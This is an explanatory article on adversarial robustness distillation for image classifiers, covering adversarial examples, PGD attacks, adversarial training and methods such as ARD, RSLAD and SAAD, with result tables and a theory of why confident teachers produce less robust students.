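# Distilling an accurate network into a student without its adversarial weaknesses

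## Why copying an accurate network also copies its weakness

In knowledge distillation, one neural network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to compress networks, for example by using a large one that is too slow for a phone to train a small one that can run there, usually with little loss of accuracy. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep giving the right answer when somebody has deliberately altered the input. A network trained only for accuracy has almost no adversarial robustness, and the same is true of a student distilled from it in the ordinary way. Adversarial robustness distillation is a family of methods intended to produce a student that is both accurate and robust. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which take in a picture and return a probability for each class on a fixed list.

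### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) revealed the problem in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, when they searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and named the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise does far less damage. A classifier of handwritten digits was still right 51% of the time when noise made the digits hard for a person to read, but adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%. Many adversarial examples also fooled other networks, including some trained on a separate half of the data, an effect researchers call transfer.

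*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains adversarial weakness starting from a linear model, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so if ε is 0.031 of the brightness range and m is 0.01, the sum rises by about 0.95. If the inputs moved in random directions instead, most of the changes would cancel and the sum would shift by only around 0.02. Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this is enough to make them vulnerable.

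Daniely and Mehalel (2026) provide more recent theoretical support in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. They prove that in a convolutional network with random weights, under mild conditions on its shape, a single gradient step usually reaches an adversarial example at essentially the shortest possible distance from the input. The theorem covers only untrained networks, but it suggests that networks start out vulnerable rather than becoming vulnerable through bad data.

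### Budgets, attackers and one step of an attack

An attacker with no limits could replace the whole picture, so every test sets a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel. The usual budget is 8/255, which means each colour value can change by at most 8 on the standard 0 to 255 scale. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack with a stated budget.

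Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute how the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) changes with each pixel. A black-box attacker has neither, and must either query the network repeatedly or build a substitute and rely on transfer. A defence tested only by transfer can look much better than it is. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network to resist attack and measured 45.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step white-box attack. The network scored 64.2% against examples made on an independently trained copy (with seven steps), and 86.0% against examples made on a copy with no robust training.

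The white-box attack in those tests was projected gradient descent, or PGD, which remains a standard tool. It repeats one update:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + a \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y))\big)$$

Here L is the loss, θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label, a is the step size, and the projection Π returns each pixel to its allowed range. Suppose one pixel has value 100, with ε = 8 and a = 2, so it can range from 92 to 108. The attack starts from a random point in that range, say 105. If raising the pixel raises the loss, the first step takes it to 107. The second would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108. All pixels move at once, and the attacker recomputes the gradient after each step because the direction that most increases the loss can change. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the version with a single step of size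 ε.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training turns the attack into part of the lesson. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep this worst loss low on average. In practice, the trainer runs a few PGD steps against the current network on each batch of images, then updates the weights on the perturbed images. Weak attacks are not a safe substitute, because at the larger budgets, networks trained on one-step examples learned to handle only those examples and had no resistance to PGD.

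Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, while the wide version of their architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and returned the same class for every image, which is much of the reason for using a teacher to train small robust networks. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) still describes adversarial training as the most effective empirical defence.

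### The distillation loss

Ordinary training uses hard labels, which give only the correct class for each picture, such as BMW. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) pointed out in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that a trained network's output contains more information. Given a picture of a BMW, the network may assign a tiny probability to "garbage truck" but a far smaller one to "carrot", and these ratios reflect how the network generalises. A soft label is a teacher's full set of probabilities, used as a training target.

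The trouble is that the small probabilities are often too small to affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the network's raw scores z by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.9975, 0.0025 and 0.00005. At T = 4 they are 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06. The order is the same, but the probabilities of the two lower-scoring classes are now large enough for the student to learn from.

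To compare the two networks' outputs, distillation uses the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions p and q are equal and positive otherwise:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

With t for the teacher, s for the student, and a superscript T for outputs at that temperature, the usual loss on an image x with label y is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(t^T(x)\,\|\,s^T(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(s(x), y\big)$$

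CE is cross-entropy, the ordinary penalty for giving the correct label too little probability, and α sets the weight of the teacher against the label. The factor T² compensates for the smaller gradients that a high temperature produces. (Papers differ in which network they put first inside the KL term.)

Soft labels can teach a student about a class it has never seen. In one of Hinton and colleagues' experiments, the student's training set contained no handwritten 3s. After the researchers corrected a single number, the student's bias for that class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s entirely from the teacher's probabilities on other digits. Soft labels might therefore also pass on a teacher's robustness, or its fragility.

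### What the student receives

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) tested this directly in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*. They distilled several teachers using only clean images, with α = 1 so that the labels had no effect, and then attacked the students with 20-step PGD. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, MobileNetV2 about 2.3 million, and WideResNet about 46 million. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image.

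| Teacher | Teacher clean / robust (%) | Student | Student clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 94.75 / 0.0 | ResNet-18 | 94.92 / 0.0 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 94.75 / 0.0 | MobileNetV2 | 93.53 / 0.0 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.54 / 44.46 | ResNet-18 | 76.13 / 40.13 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.54 / 44.46 | MobileNetV2 | 76.86 / 38.21 |
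| WideResNet, adversarial training | 84.41 / 45.75 | MobileNetV2 | 92.49 / 5.46 |
| WideResNet, TRADES | 84.92 / 56.61 | MobileNetV2 | 85.6 / 21.69 |
| WideResNet, adversarial training (CIFAR-100) | 59.9 / 28.36 | MobileNetV2 | 25.54 / 1.30 |

The top two rows are the baseline. Both students match an accurate teacher almost perfectly on clean images, and one slightly exceeds it, but the attack defeats both on every test image. These runs used a temperature of 30, so soft labels alone did not help. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed high-temperature distillation as a defence in its own right, but stronger attacks soon broke it.

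When the teacher was an adversarially trained ResNet-18, however, the ResNet-18 student kept about nine tenths of its teacher's robust accuracy without training on any attacked images. This was the paper's surprising result. It meant that one compute-heavy round of adversarial training could in principle supply many students that each take little compute to train.

The lower rows show how fragile the result was. The TRADES WideResNet was the most robust teacher in the set, but its student was much less robust than the students of the weaker ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, almost no robustness transferred. Unusually, the student of the adversarially trained WideResNet reached 92.49% clean accuracy, eight points above its teacher. It must therefore have disagreed with the teacher on at least 8% of the test images, so it was not a close copy.

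Even a small weight on the true labels makes the student less robust. For the MobileNetV2 student of the robust ResNet-18, lowering α from 1 to 0.99 cut robust accuracy from 38.21% to 28.36%. At 0.95, robust accuracy fell to 9.65%, while clean accuracy rose to 91.58%. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) weighted teacher and labels equally in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, which probably explains much of their more pessimistic conclusion. Their MobileNetV2 student of a TRADES WideResNet had 5.97% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.003 (less than one brightness level), the robust teacher scored 59.4% and its ResNet-18 student 1.5%, no better than the 2.0% of a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher.

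### Agreement at a point and behaviour around it

Copying an accurate network also copies its weakness because every term in the loss compares outputs at a training image x, while an attack changes the input to x + δ. Shao and colleagues showed formally that a student can match its teacher exactly at every training image and still give different answers nearby, because the loss does not constrain the slope of the difference between their outputs.

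Suppose two networks each take a single input x, and a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". Near x = 0.5, the teacher's score is constant at 1, while the student's is 1 − 50(x − 0.5). Both networks give 1 at x = 0.5, so the distillation loss there is zero. If x increases by 8/255, about 0.031, the teacher still gives 1, but the student gives −0.57 and labels the cat a dog. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values that can each be changed, and distillation constrains only the student's ten output values at the image itself.

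Students of a robust teacher, on the other hand, sometimes inherit much of its robustness. This seems to be partly because matching the teacher's outputs at many points also brings the student's slopes closer to the teacher's. Shao and colleagues measured the gap between teacher and student in the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It was 4.10 for a MobileNetV2 trained on labels alone and 1.96 after plain distillation, so the gap shrank by roughly half even though no term in the loss targeted it. When they added a penalty on this gap, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 5.97% to 17.81%. Consistent with this explanation, Goldblum and colleagues found that random flips and crops of the training images, which give the student more points at which to match the teacher, raised robust accuracy from 32.05% to 38.21%.

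"Copying the weakness" is a loose description of the 0% results, because a student can be just as fragile without a teacher. In the tests of Shao and colleagues, a MobileNetV2 trained on labels alone also scored 0.00% under attack at 8/255. Ordinary training produces this fragility, and a clean teacher does not correct it.

Separate evidence suggests that students can pick up a teacher's particular mistakes. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compared distilled students with control networks trained without the teacher's information. In many settings the students resembled the teacher barely more than the controls did. Where the resemblance was substantial, agreement tended to increase more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones. In one image experiment that weighted the teacher's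 outputs heavily in training, distillation raised agreement on wrong answers by about 12 percentage points, far more than on right ones. These were errors on ordinary test images, so the result does not show that students copy a teacher's errors under attack. It still makes it unwise to train a student on a clean teacher's answers to attacked images, because nearly all of those answers can be wrong.

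### The goal stated precisely

Call the accurate but fragile network the clean teacher, t. For an image x with correct label y, let x* be an attacked version within the budget. The student s should satisfy two conditions:

$$s(x) \approx t(x), \qquad \arg\max_i s_i(x^*) = y \;\text{ even where }\; \arg\max_i t_i(x^*) \neq y$$

The student should match the clean teacher on the clean image x and avoid the teacher's wrong answers on the attacked image x*. Plain distillation trains the student only to match the teacher on x. Goldblum and colleagues later put attacked images into the KL term, and *CIARD* (2025), short for Cyclic Iterative Adversarial Robustness Distillation, adds a push loss that rewards the student for moving away from the clean teacher's errors.

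The condition on x* applies only where the teacher is wrong. An image altered to fool the student may not fool the teacher, in which case the student has no teacher error to avoid. Even when the teacher is wrong, avoiding its answer isn't enough, because with ten classes the student could still choose any of eight other wrong answers. The student has to learn the right answer from the true label or from a second teacher trained on attacked images.

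## Choosing a clean teacher and a robust teacher

The student has to match an accurate network on clean images and give correct answers on attacked ones, which usually requires two different teachers. *CIARD* uses a typical pair of teachers for each dataset. In the table, FGSM is the single-step attack, and the PGD column covers two 20-step variants. The numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth and width.

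| Dataset | Teacher | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean: ResNet-56 | 93.18 | 19.18 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust: WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92 | 60.87 | 55.30 to 56.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean: WideResNet-22-6 | 72.55 | 25.19 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust: WideResNet-70-16 | 63.56 | 43.69 | 30.95 to 32.24 |

The student is trained to match the clean teacher's outputs on clean images and the robust teacher's outputs on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the robust teacher mislabels 15% of clean test images, compared with 7% for the clean teacher.

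The clean teacher does not have to be an unusually strong network. Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, trained a ResNet-18 on labels alone to 94.65% clean accuracy, higher than that of CIARD's clean teacher. ResNet-18 is one of CIARD's two student architectures, so that student could learn the clean task without help. The clean teacher can still limit how much clean accuracy the student loses when it also trains on attacked images.

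Zi and colleagues also tested whether a clean teacher could supply the targets for attacked images. Their method, RSLAD, trains the student on an attacked image to match the teacher's output on the clean original, so even a clean teacher's targets are mostly correct. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is now the standard test. A ResNet-18 student reached 51.49% with a robust teacher's soft labels, 47.88% with no teacher and true labels smoothed by a fixed amount, and 42.87% with a clean teacher's soft labels. The clean teacher's targets put almost all the probability on the correct class, so the harm seems to have come from their confidence rather than wrong answers.

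### The most robust teacher can be a poor one

A single network that is both accurate and robust could replace the pair of teachers, and such networks existed by 2024. One WideResNet-94-16 correctly classifies 93.68% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. It is slightly more accurate than CIARD's clean teacher and far more robust than CIARD's robust teacher.

It turned out to be a bad teacher. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, took 15 robust networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard with downloadable models, and distilled each into a ResNet-18 with six different methods. Four of the teachers appear below, with the results for students distilled by RSLAD. (The WideResNet-34-10 here has the same architecture as CIARD's robust teacher but different training.)

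| Teacher | Teacher clean / AutoAttack (%) | Student AutoAttack (%) | Robust overfitting (points) | Adversarial variance | Transferable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 / 73.71 | 44.07 | 5.44 | 0.0834 | 0.199 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54 / 64.20 | 50.94 | 0.20 | 0.0267 | 0.677 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.50 / 63.38 | 41.08 | 7.01 | 0.3058 | 0.149 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 85.21 / 56.94 | 52.21 | 0.15 | 0.0059 | 0.981 |

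The least robust of these teachers produced the most robust student. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher reached 46.46% robust accuracy, higher than the student of the leaderboard's strongest network. That student scored about 84% on clean images, so its teacher's clean accuracy did not transfer well either.

### The capacity explanation

Zi and colleagues had seen something similar in 2021 and called it robust saturation. They distilled a ResNet-18 from six teachers of increasing size. The student's robustness rose with teacher size up to WideResNet-34-10, then fell with WideResNet-34-20 and WideResNet-70-16. They concluded that a large teacher becomes too complex for a small student to learn from, and recommended a moderately large one.

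However, the experiment could not isolate the effect of teacher size. Zi and colleagues used TRADES for the four smaller teachers but took the two largest from another research group, so the training recipe changed at the same point where the student's robustness began to fall.

Lee and Chung's larger set of 15 teachers is evidence against size as the main cause. Four of them are WideResNet-28-10 networks with about 36 million parameters each, yet their students' robust accuracy, averaged over the six methods, ranged from 41.81% to 48.50%. Students of a teacher seven times larger averaged 50.20%. Another teacher was a ResNet-18, so it had no capacity gap with its students, but they averaged 45.37%, slightly below the network trained with TRADES and no teacher.

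In their follow-up paper, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung kept the architecture fixed. They trained a ResNet-18 adversarially and saved it twice, at its most robust epoch and at the end of training, when it had overfitted. They then used each copy to teach a new ResNet-18. The earlier copy reduced overfitting in its student, and the later copy made it worse.

### Confidence, variance and transfer

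The harmful teachers had very confident outputs on images attacked to fool the student. Lee and Chung measured this with entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With ten classes, entropy ranges from zero, when one class has all the probability, to about 2.30, when all are equally likely. A teacher that gives the correct class 0.99 and splits the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.08. One that gives the correct class 0.55, with the rest again split evenly, has an entropy of 1.68. Both teachers predict the correct class, but the first one's output is close to a hard label and contains little extra information.

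The two harmful teachers in the table were usually right even when their output had high entropy. Lee and Chung sorted the attacked training images by the entropy of the teacher's output, and both teachers were right more than 94% of the time on the 20% of images with the highest entropy.

Students of the confident teachers showed robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images while still rising on training images. Lee and Chung measured it as the drop in test accuracy under 20-step PGD from the best epoch to the last. Training ran for 200 epochs, and accuracy usually peaked soon after epoch 100, when they cut the learning rate. The student of the WideResNet-94-16 lost 5.44 points after its peak, compared with 0.15 for the student of the WideResNet-34-10.

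Adversarial variance measures how much the student depends on which training images it happened to see. Lee and Chung split the training set into two random halves and distilled one student on each from the same teacher. They attacked both students on each test image and compared the outputs ŷ with their normalised geometric mean ȳ:

$$\mathrm{AVar} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar{y}\,\|\,\hat{y})\big]$$

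Suppose there are two classes, and two students output (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) under attack. The geometric mean of their outputs is (0.5, 0.5) and the variance is 0.22. The variance would be zero if the students agreed. It is one of three terms in the student's expected loss under attack, along with the noise in the labels and the bias, which measures how far the typical student is from the truth.

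Lee and Chung tested whether confidence causes the variance by mixing increasing amounts of the true label into the outputs of WideResNet-70-16, a helpful teacher. Variance rose steadily with the amount. This is better evidence than a comparison between teachers, because only the sharpness of the targets changed.

Their last measure is the share of transferable adversarial samples. They describe it as the fraction of student-made attacks that also work on the teacher, but the formal test does not require the teacher to make a mistake. Write t′ for the robust teacher, δ_S for the perturbation that attacks the student and δ_T for the one that attacks the teacher. An image counts as transferable if

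$$\mathrm{KL}\big(t'(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,t'(x)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(t'(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,t'(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

When the teacher is given an image altered to attack the student, its output must be at least as close to its output on an image altered to attack the teacher as to its output on the clean image. This condition held for 98.1% of training images with the WideResNet-34-10 and for 19.9% with the WideResNet-94-16. Where it fails, the altered image is difficult for the student, but the teacher's output is almost the same as on the clean image.

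Across the 15 teachers, the share generally rises with the student's robustness, but one teacher with a share of 0.81 gave students averaging 48.84%, while another with 0.68 gave 50.20%. There is also only modest evidence that transferable images are better training material. After 90 epochs on all 50,000 images, Lee and Chung continued training on only the 4,839 transferable ones and reached 44.00% under AutoAttack. Continuing on the other 45,161 gave 43.05%, and continuing on the full set gave 44.42%.

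### Weighting the training images

Lee and Chung therefore kept every image and changed how much each one counts. Their method, Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD), multiplies each image's distillation loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked image:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big(t'(x_i^*)\big)\,\mathcal{L}_i$$

In the two example outputs above, the image with entropy 1.68 counts about 21 times as much as the one with entropy 0.08. Entropy is a rough substitute for the transferability test, which would require a separate attack on a large teacher for every image. It predicts which images are transferable with an AUC of 0.772, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

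With the WideResNet-94-16 as teacher, the ResNet-18 student's AutoAttack accuracy rose from 44.94% under the base method, IGDM, to 50.34%, and a MobileNetV2 student's rose from 43.57% to 49.88%. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100 (24.81% to 27.58%) and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes (22.52% to 23.42%).

SAAD also averages the student's weights over the later epochs, a known remedy for robust overfitting, and some of its gain came from this averaging rather than from the weighting. With the WideResNet-28-10 as teacher, SAAD beat IGDM by 5.6 points, but adding the same averaging to IGDM closed 3.4 points of that gap. The remaining 2.2 points are a fairer estimate of what the weighting adds in that setting.

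A variant called SAAD-C adds a loss to recover clean accuracy. The loss matches the student to the teacher on clean images, giving most weight to those that SAAD downweights. With the WideResNet-28-10 teacher, clean accuracy rose from 83.69% to 86.39%, while robust accuracy fell from 50.35% to 49.72%. The results are sensitive to the coefficient of the clean loss. When Lee and Chung increased it from 0.2 to 0.3, clean accuracy rose by another 1.7 points, but robust accuracy dropped by 7 points.

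Weighting made almost no difference with a good teacher. A WideResNet-34-20 trained by the same recipe as the helpful WideResNet-34-10 produced students with 52.55% robust accuracy under IGDM and 52.69% under SAAD. Both beat the student that SAAD produced with the leaderboard's strongest network. Choosing a suitable teacher is therefore better than correcting for an unsuitable one, and weighting is most useful when the teacher is fixed or its quality is unknown.

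### Images that a small network cannot learn

None of this explains why a confident and correct teacher would do harm. In the follow-up paper, Lee and Chung proposed that the harm comes from training images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly.

To find these images, they trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. Two of the methods used no teacher, and the other four distilled from the four teachers in the table above. They took every network at its most robust epoch and attacked it on the training set. An image is "robustly unlearnable" for an architecture if all 60 networks get it wrong, and "learnable" if all 60 get it right.

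| Architecture | Unlearnable images, of 50,000 |
|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 |

Larger networks have fewer unlearnable images, so most of these images are not simply mislabelled or corrupt. Lee and Chung report the same two counts for the WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100, 1,559 unlearnable and 16,397 learnable, so one of the tables probably contains a copying error, but the trend does not depend on it. The unlearnable set also shrinks with the perturbation budget, to 642 images at 4/255 and 38 at 2/255 for ResNet-18.

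ResNet-18 seems to memorise its unlearnable images one by one, without learning anything from them that helps on new images. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of these images and trained the network adversarially without a teacher. By the end of training, it gave almost all of them their shuffled labels, even under attack. Its robust accuracy on test images followed nearly the same curve as with the true labels. When they shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable images, test accuracy fell badly.

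### The two-layer model

Lee and Chung proved a version of this for a simplified network. Each input consists of several patches, and its label y is +1 or −1. One patch contains a signal and the others contain random noise. In learnable inputs the signal points along a direction u, and in unlearnable inputs along a different direction v. The student is a two-layer network whose weights always have a zero component along v, so it cannot detect the signal in unlearnable inputs.

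Both teachers in the model are robust, confident and correct on learnable inputs. On unlearnable inputs, the "good" teacher cannot detect v either and gives each label a probability of one half, while the "bad" teacher detects v and is confident in the correct label. The "bad" teacher is the more capable network, and is called "bad" only because of its effect on this student.

The mechanism is visible in one derivative. Let z be the student's output multiplied by y, so that a positive z means a correct answer. Let σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) be the student's probability for the correct label, and a the teacher's. The distillation loss then has the slope

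$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dz} = \sigma(z) - a$$

On an unlearnable input, the student starts with z near 0, so σ(z) is about 0.5. With the good teacher, a is also 0.5 and the slope is zero, so the input hardly changes the student. With the bad teacher, a is close to 1 and the slope is about −0.5, so training keeps pushing z up. The student cannot use v, so it memorises the noise in the remaining patches, which is the only other thing that distinguishes the input. An attacker can later add a little of the memorised pattern to a new input and override the signal the student did learn.

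The theorem states that, with high probability, the student learns u from either teacher. The student's error under attack on new learnable inputs then tends to zero with the good teacher, but is at least about one half with the bad one, which is no better than chance. Adversarial training without a teacher fails in the same way once the training set contains a few unlearnable inputs, because a hard label is as confident as the bad teacher.

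The proof needs strong assumptions. The dimension of each patch must be at least on the order of the number of training inputs squared, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. The number of unlearnable inputs can grow only as the logarithm of that dimension, while for ResNet-18 they make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. During training, the attacker may change only the signal patch, and only along the signal's own direction. The good teacher must give every class exactly equal probability on unlearnable inputs. Its guarantee covers only a limited training time, but the bad teacher's student fails within that time.

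The predicted pattern still appears well outside these conditions. Lee and Chung's simulation used 200 inputs with patches of dimension 100, far below the dimension the theorem requires, and the students of the two teachers still diverged as expected. On CIFAR-10, Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable images with unlearnable ones. Robust test accuracy fell for the student of the WideResNet-28-10 but stayed stable for the student of the WideResNet-34-10. The theorem is best read as a precise account of one way distillation can fail, and the experiments are the evidence that this failure matters in real networks.

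In this theory, as in the capacity explanation, a student's limits matter, but the harm comes from a teacher's confidence on images beyond those limits. Larger teachers can learn more of these images, so they are more likely to be confident on them, which could account for the fall that Zi and colleagues saw. The poor results of the ResNet-18 teacher's students fit less well, because those students had the same architecture as their teacher and could in principle represent anything it could. That teacher had trained on additional, artificially generated images, so what a network can learn robustly probably depends on its data as well as its architecture.

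### Testing a teacher before using it

The transferable share is awkward for choosing a teacher, because measuring it requires a student and Lee and Chung's figures come from students they had already distilled. The theory suggests a cheaper test, which Lee and Chung call the unlearnable-entropy criterion:

1. Train one reference network adversarially without a teacher, and keep it at its most robust epoch.
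2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies under attack, as an approximation to the unlearnable set.
3. Give the attacked versions of these images to each candidate teacher and average the entropy of its outputs.
4. Choose the teacher with the highest average.

Across 19 public CIFAR-10 teachers, this average had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's eventual robust accuracy. The teacher's own AutoAttack accuracy was a poor guide, and if anything pointed the wrong way. For the four teachers in the earlier table, the entropies and the accuracies of their ResNet-18 students under attack were:

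| Teacher | Entropy on unlearnable images | Student robust accuracy at 8/255 (%) | At 2/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1.906 | 55.47 | 80.18 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1.582 | 53.48 | 81.42 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 0.872 | 44.39 | 79.89 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.198 | 41.85 | 79.46 |

The students differ by almost 14 points at the usual budget but by only 2 at 2/255, where almost no images are unlearnable. The theory predicts this pattern, which there would be no reason to expect from size alone.

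The choice of teacher also mattered more than the choice of distillation method. Lee and Chung ran five methods with a low-entropy teacher (0.059) and a high-entropy one (1.882). Students averaged 40.68% accuracy under AutoAttack with the low-entropy teacher and 50.59% with the high-entropy one. The best and worst methods differed by about 5 points with the low-entropy teacher and 4 with the high-entropy one. The best method with the low-entropy teacher (43.91%) did worse than the worst method with the high-entropy teacher (48.66%).

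Entropy cannot be the only requirement, because a network that gave every class the same probability would score highest and teach the student nothing. Lee and Chung considered only teachers more robust than the student could become through adversarial training alone, and the entropy criterion makes sense only for such teachers. They confirmed that unlearnable images also exist in CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, but they compared the 19 teachers on CIFAR-10.

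By these standards, CIARD's choice of a moderately robust teacher over the strongest available is defensible. However, testing the teacher before training may not show whether it is suitable, because CIARD later retrains it on the student's attacked images with hard labels. This could make the teacher more confident on the images where uncertainty seems to help.

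## Making the attacked training images and setting the targets

With a robust teacher, the trainer has to choose which loss the attack maximises when it alters a training image, and which teacher output the student must match on the altered image. Four methods published between 2019 and 2023 (ARD, RSLAD, AdaAD and IGDM) differ mainly in these choices, and a fifth, CGARD, followed in 2026.

In the formulas below, s is the student, t′ the robust teacher, x a clean image with label y, and x* its attacked version. The papers order the two networks differently inside the KL term, but here the teacher always comes first.

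All five methods share the same basic training step:

1. Add a little random noise to the clean image.
2. Take 10 PGD steps of 2/255 that raise the attack loss, within the usual budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the teacher's output, which becomes the target.
4. Update the student's weights once to reduce the training loss.

Ten steps of 2/255 could move a pixel by 20/255, two and a half times the budget, so the attack has enough steps to reverse direction. These steps take up most of the computing time. Goldblum and colleagues needed 41.06 hours on one graphics card to train a MobileNetV2 this way, compared with 5.13 hours for distillation on clean images. Adversarial training without a teacher took 41.09 hours, so using a teacher made almost no difference to the training time.

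### ARD: attacking with the label, matching the teacher

Adversarially Robust Distillation, or ARD, is the method that Goldblum and colleagues proposed after finding that plain distillation passes on robustness so unreliably:

$$x^* = x + \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{CE}\big(s(x+\delta), y\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(t'^{\,T}(x)\,\|\,s^T(x^*)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(s(x), y\big)$$

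The training loss is the ordinary distillation loss, except that the student's output in the KL term comes from the attacked image. The teacher's output still comes from the clean image, so the trainer can compute it once and store it.

With the TRADES WideResNet as teacher, a MobileNetV2 student reached 50.42% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with ARD, compared with 21.69% after plain distillation, while clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 82.63%. The same network scored 80.50% clean and 46.90% robust after adversarial training without a teacher. On CIFAR-100, where plain distillation had transferred almost no robustness, an ARD student reached 27.64% robust accuracy, close to its teacher's 28.36%.

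ARD is closely related to adversarial training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves that matching the teacher is the same as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the label, provided the attacked image and the teacher's output are fixed. The two losses differ only by the entropy of the teacher's output, which the student cannot change.

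Goldblum and colleagues also tried two variations that later methods adopted. Using KL divergence as the attack loss lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness, and taking the teacher's output from the attacked image lowered both clean accuracy and robustness. Later experiments suggest that each variation failed because it changed only half of the procedure.

### RSLAD: the same soft label in both places

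In ARD, the attack and the training loss have different targets. The attack looks for an image to which the student gives the true label too little probability, but the student then learns to match the teacher's soft label. Zi and colleagues removed the mismatch in RSLAD (Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation), which uses the teacher's output on the clean image everywhere and never uses the true label:

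$$x^* = x + \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(t'(x)\,\|\,s(x+\delta)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(t'(x)\,\|\,s(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(t'(x)\,\|\,s(x^*)\big)$$

They also fixed the temperature at 1, having found that a higher one was unnecessary with a robust teacher. To see which change mattered, they swapped the losses one at a time, training a ResNet-18 for 300 epochs in each case:

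| Attack loss | Training loss | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | ARD | 84.40 | 49.70 |
| RSLAD | ARD | 84.70 | 50.35 |
| ARD | RSLAD | 84.44 | 49.94 |
| RSLAD | RSLAD | 83.38 | 51.49 |

Zi and colleagues concluded that the attack loss matters more, but the two single swaps differ by only 0.41 points. The swaps work better together. Separately they add 0.65 and 0.24 points of robust accuracy, while together they add 1.79 points and reduce clean accuracy by one point. One would expect the larger combined gain if the benefit comes from training the student against the same target that the attack used.

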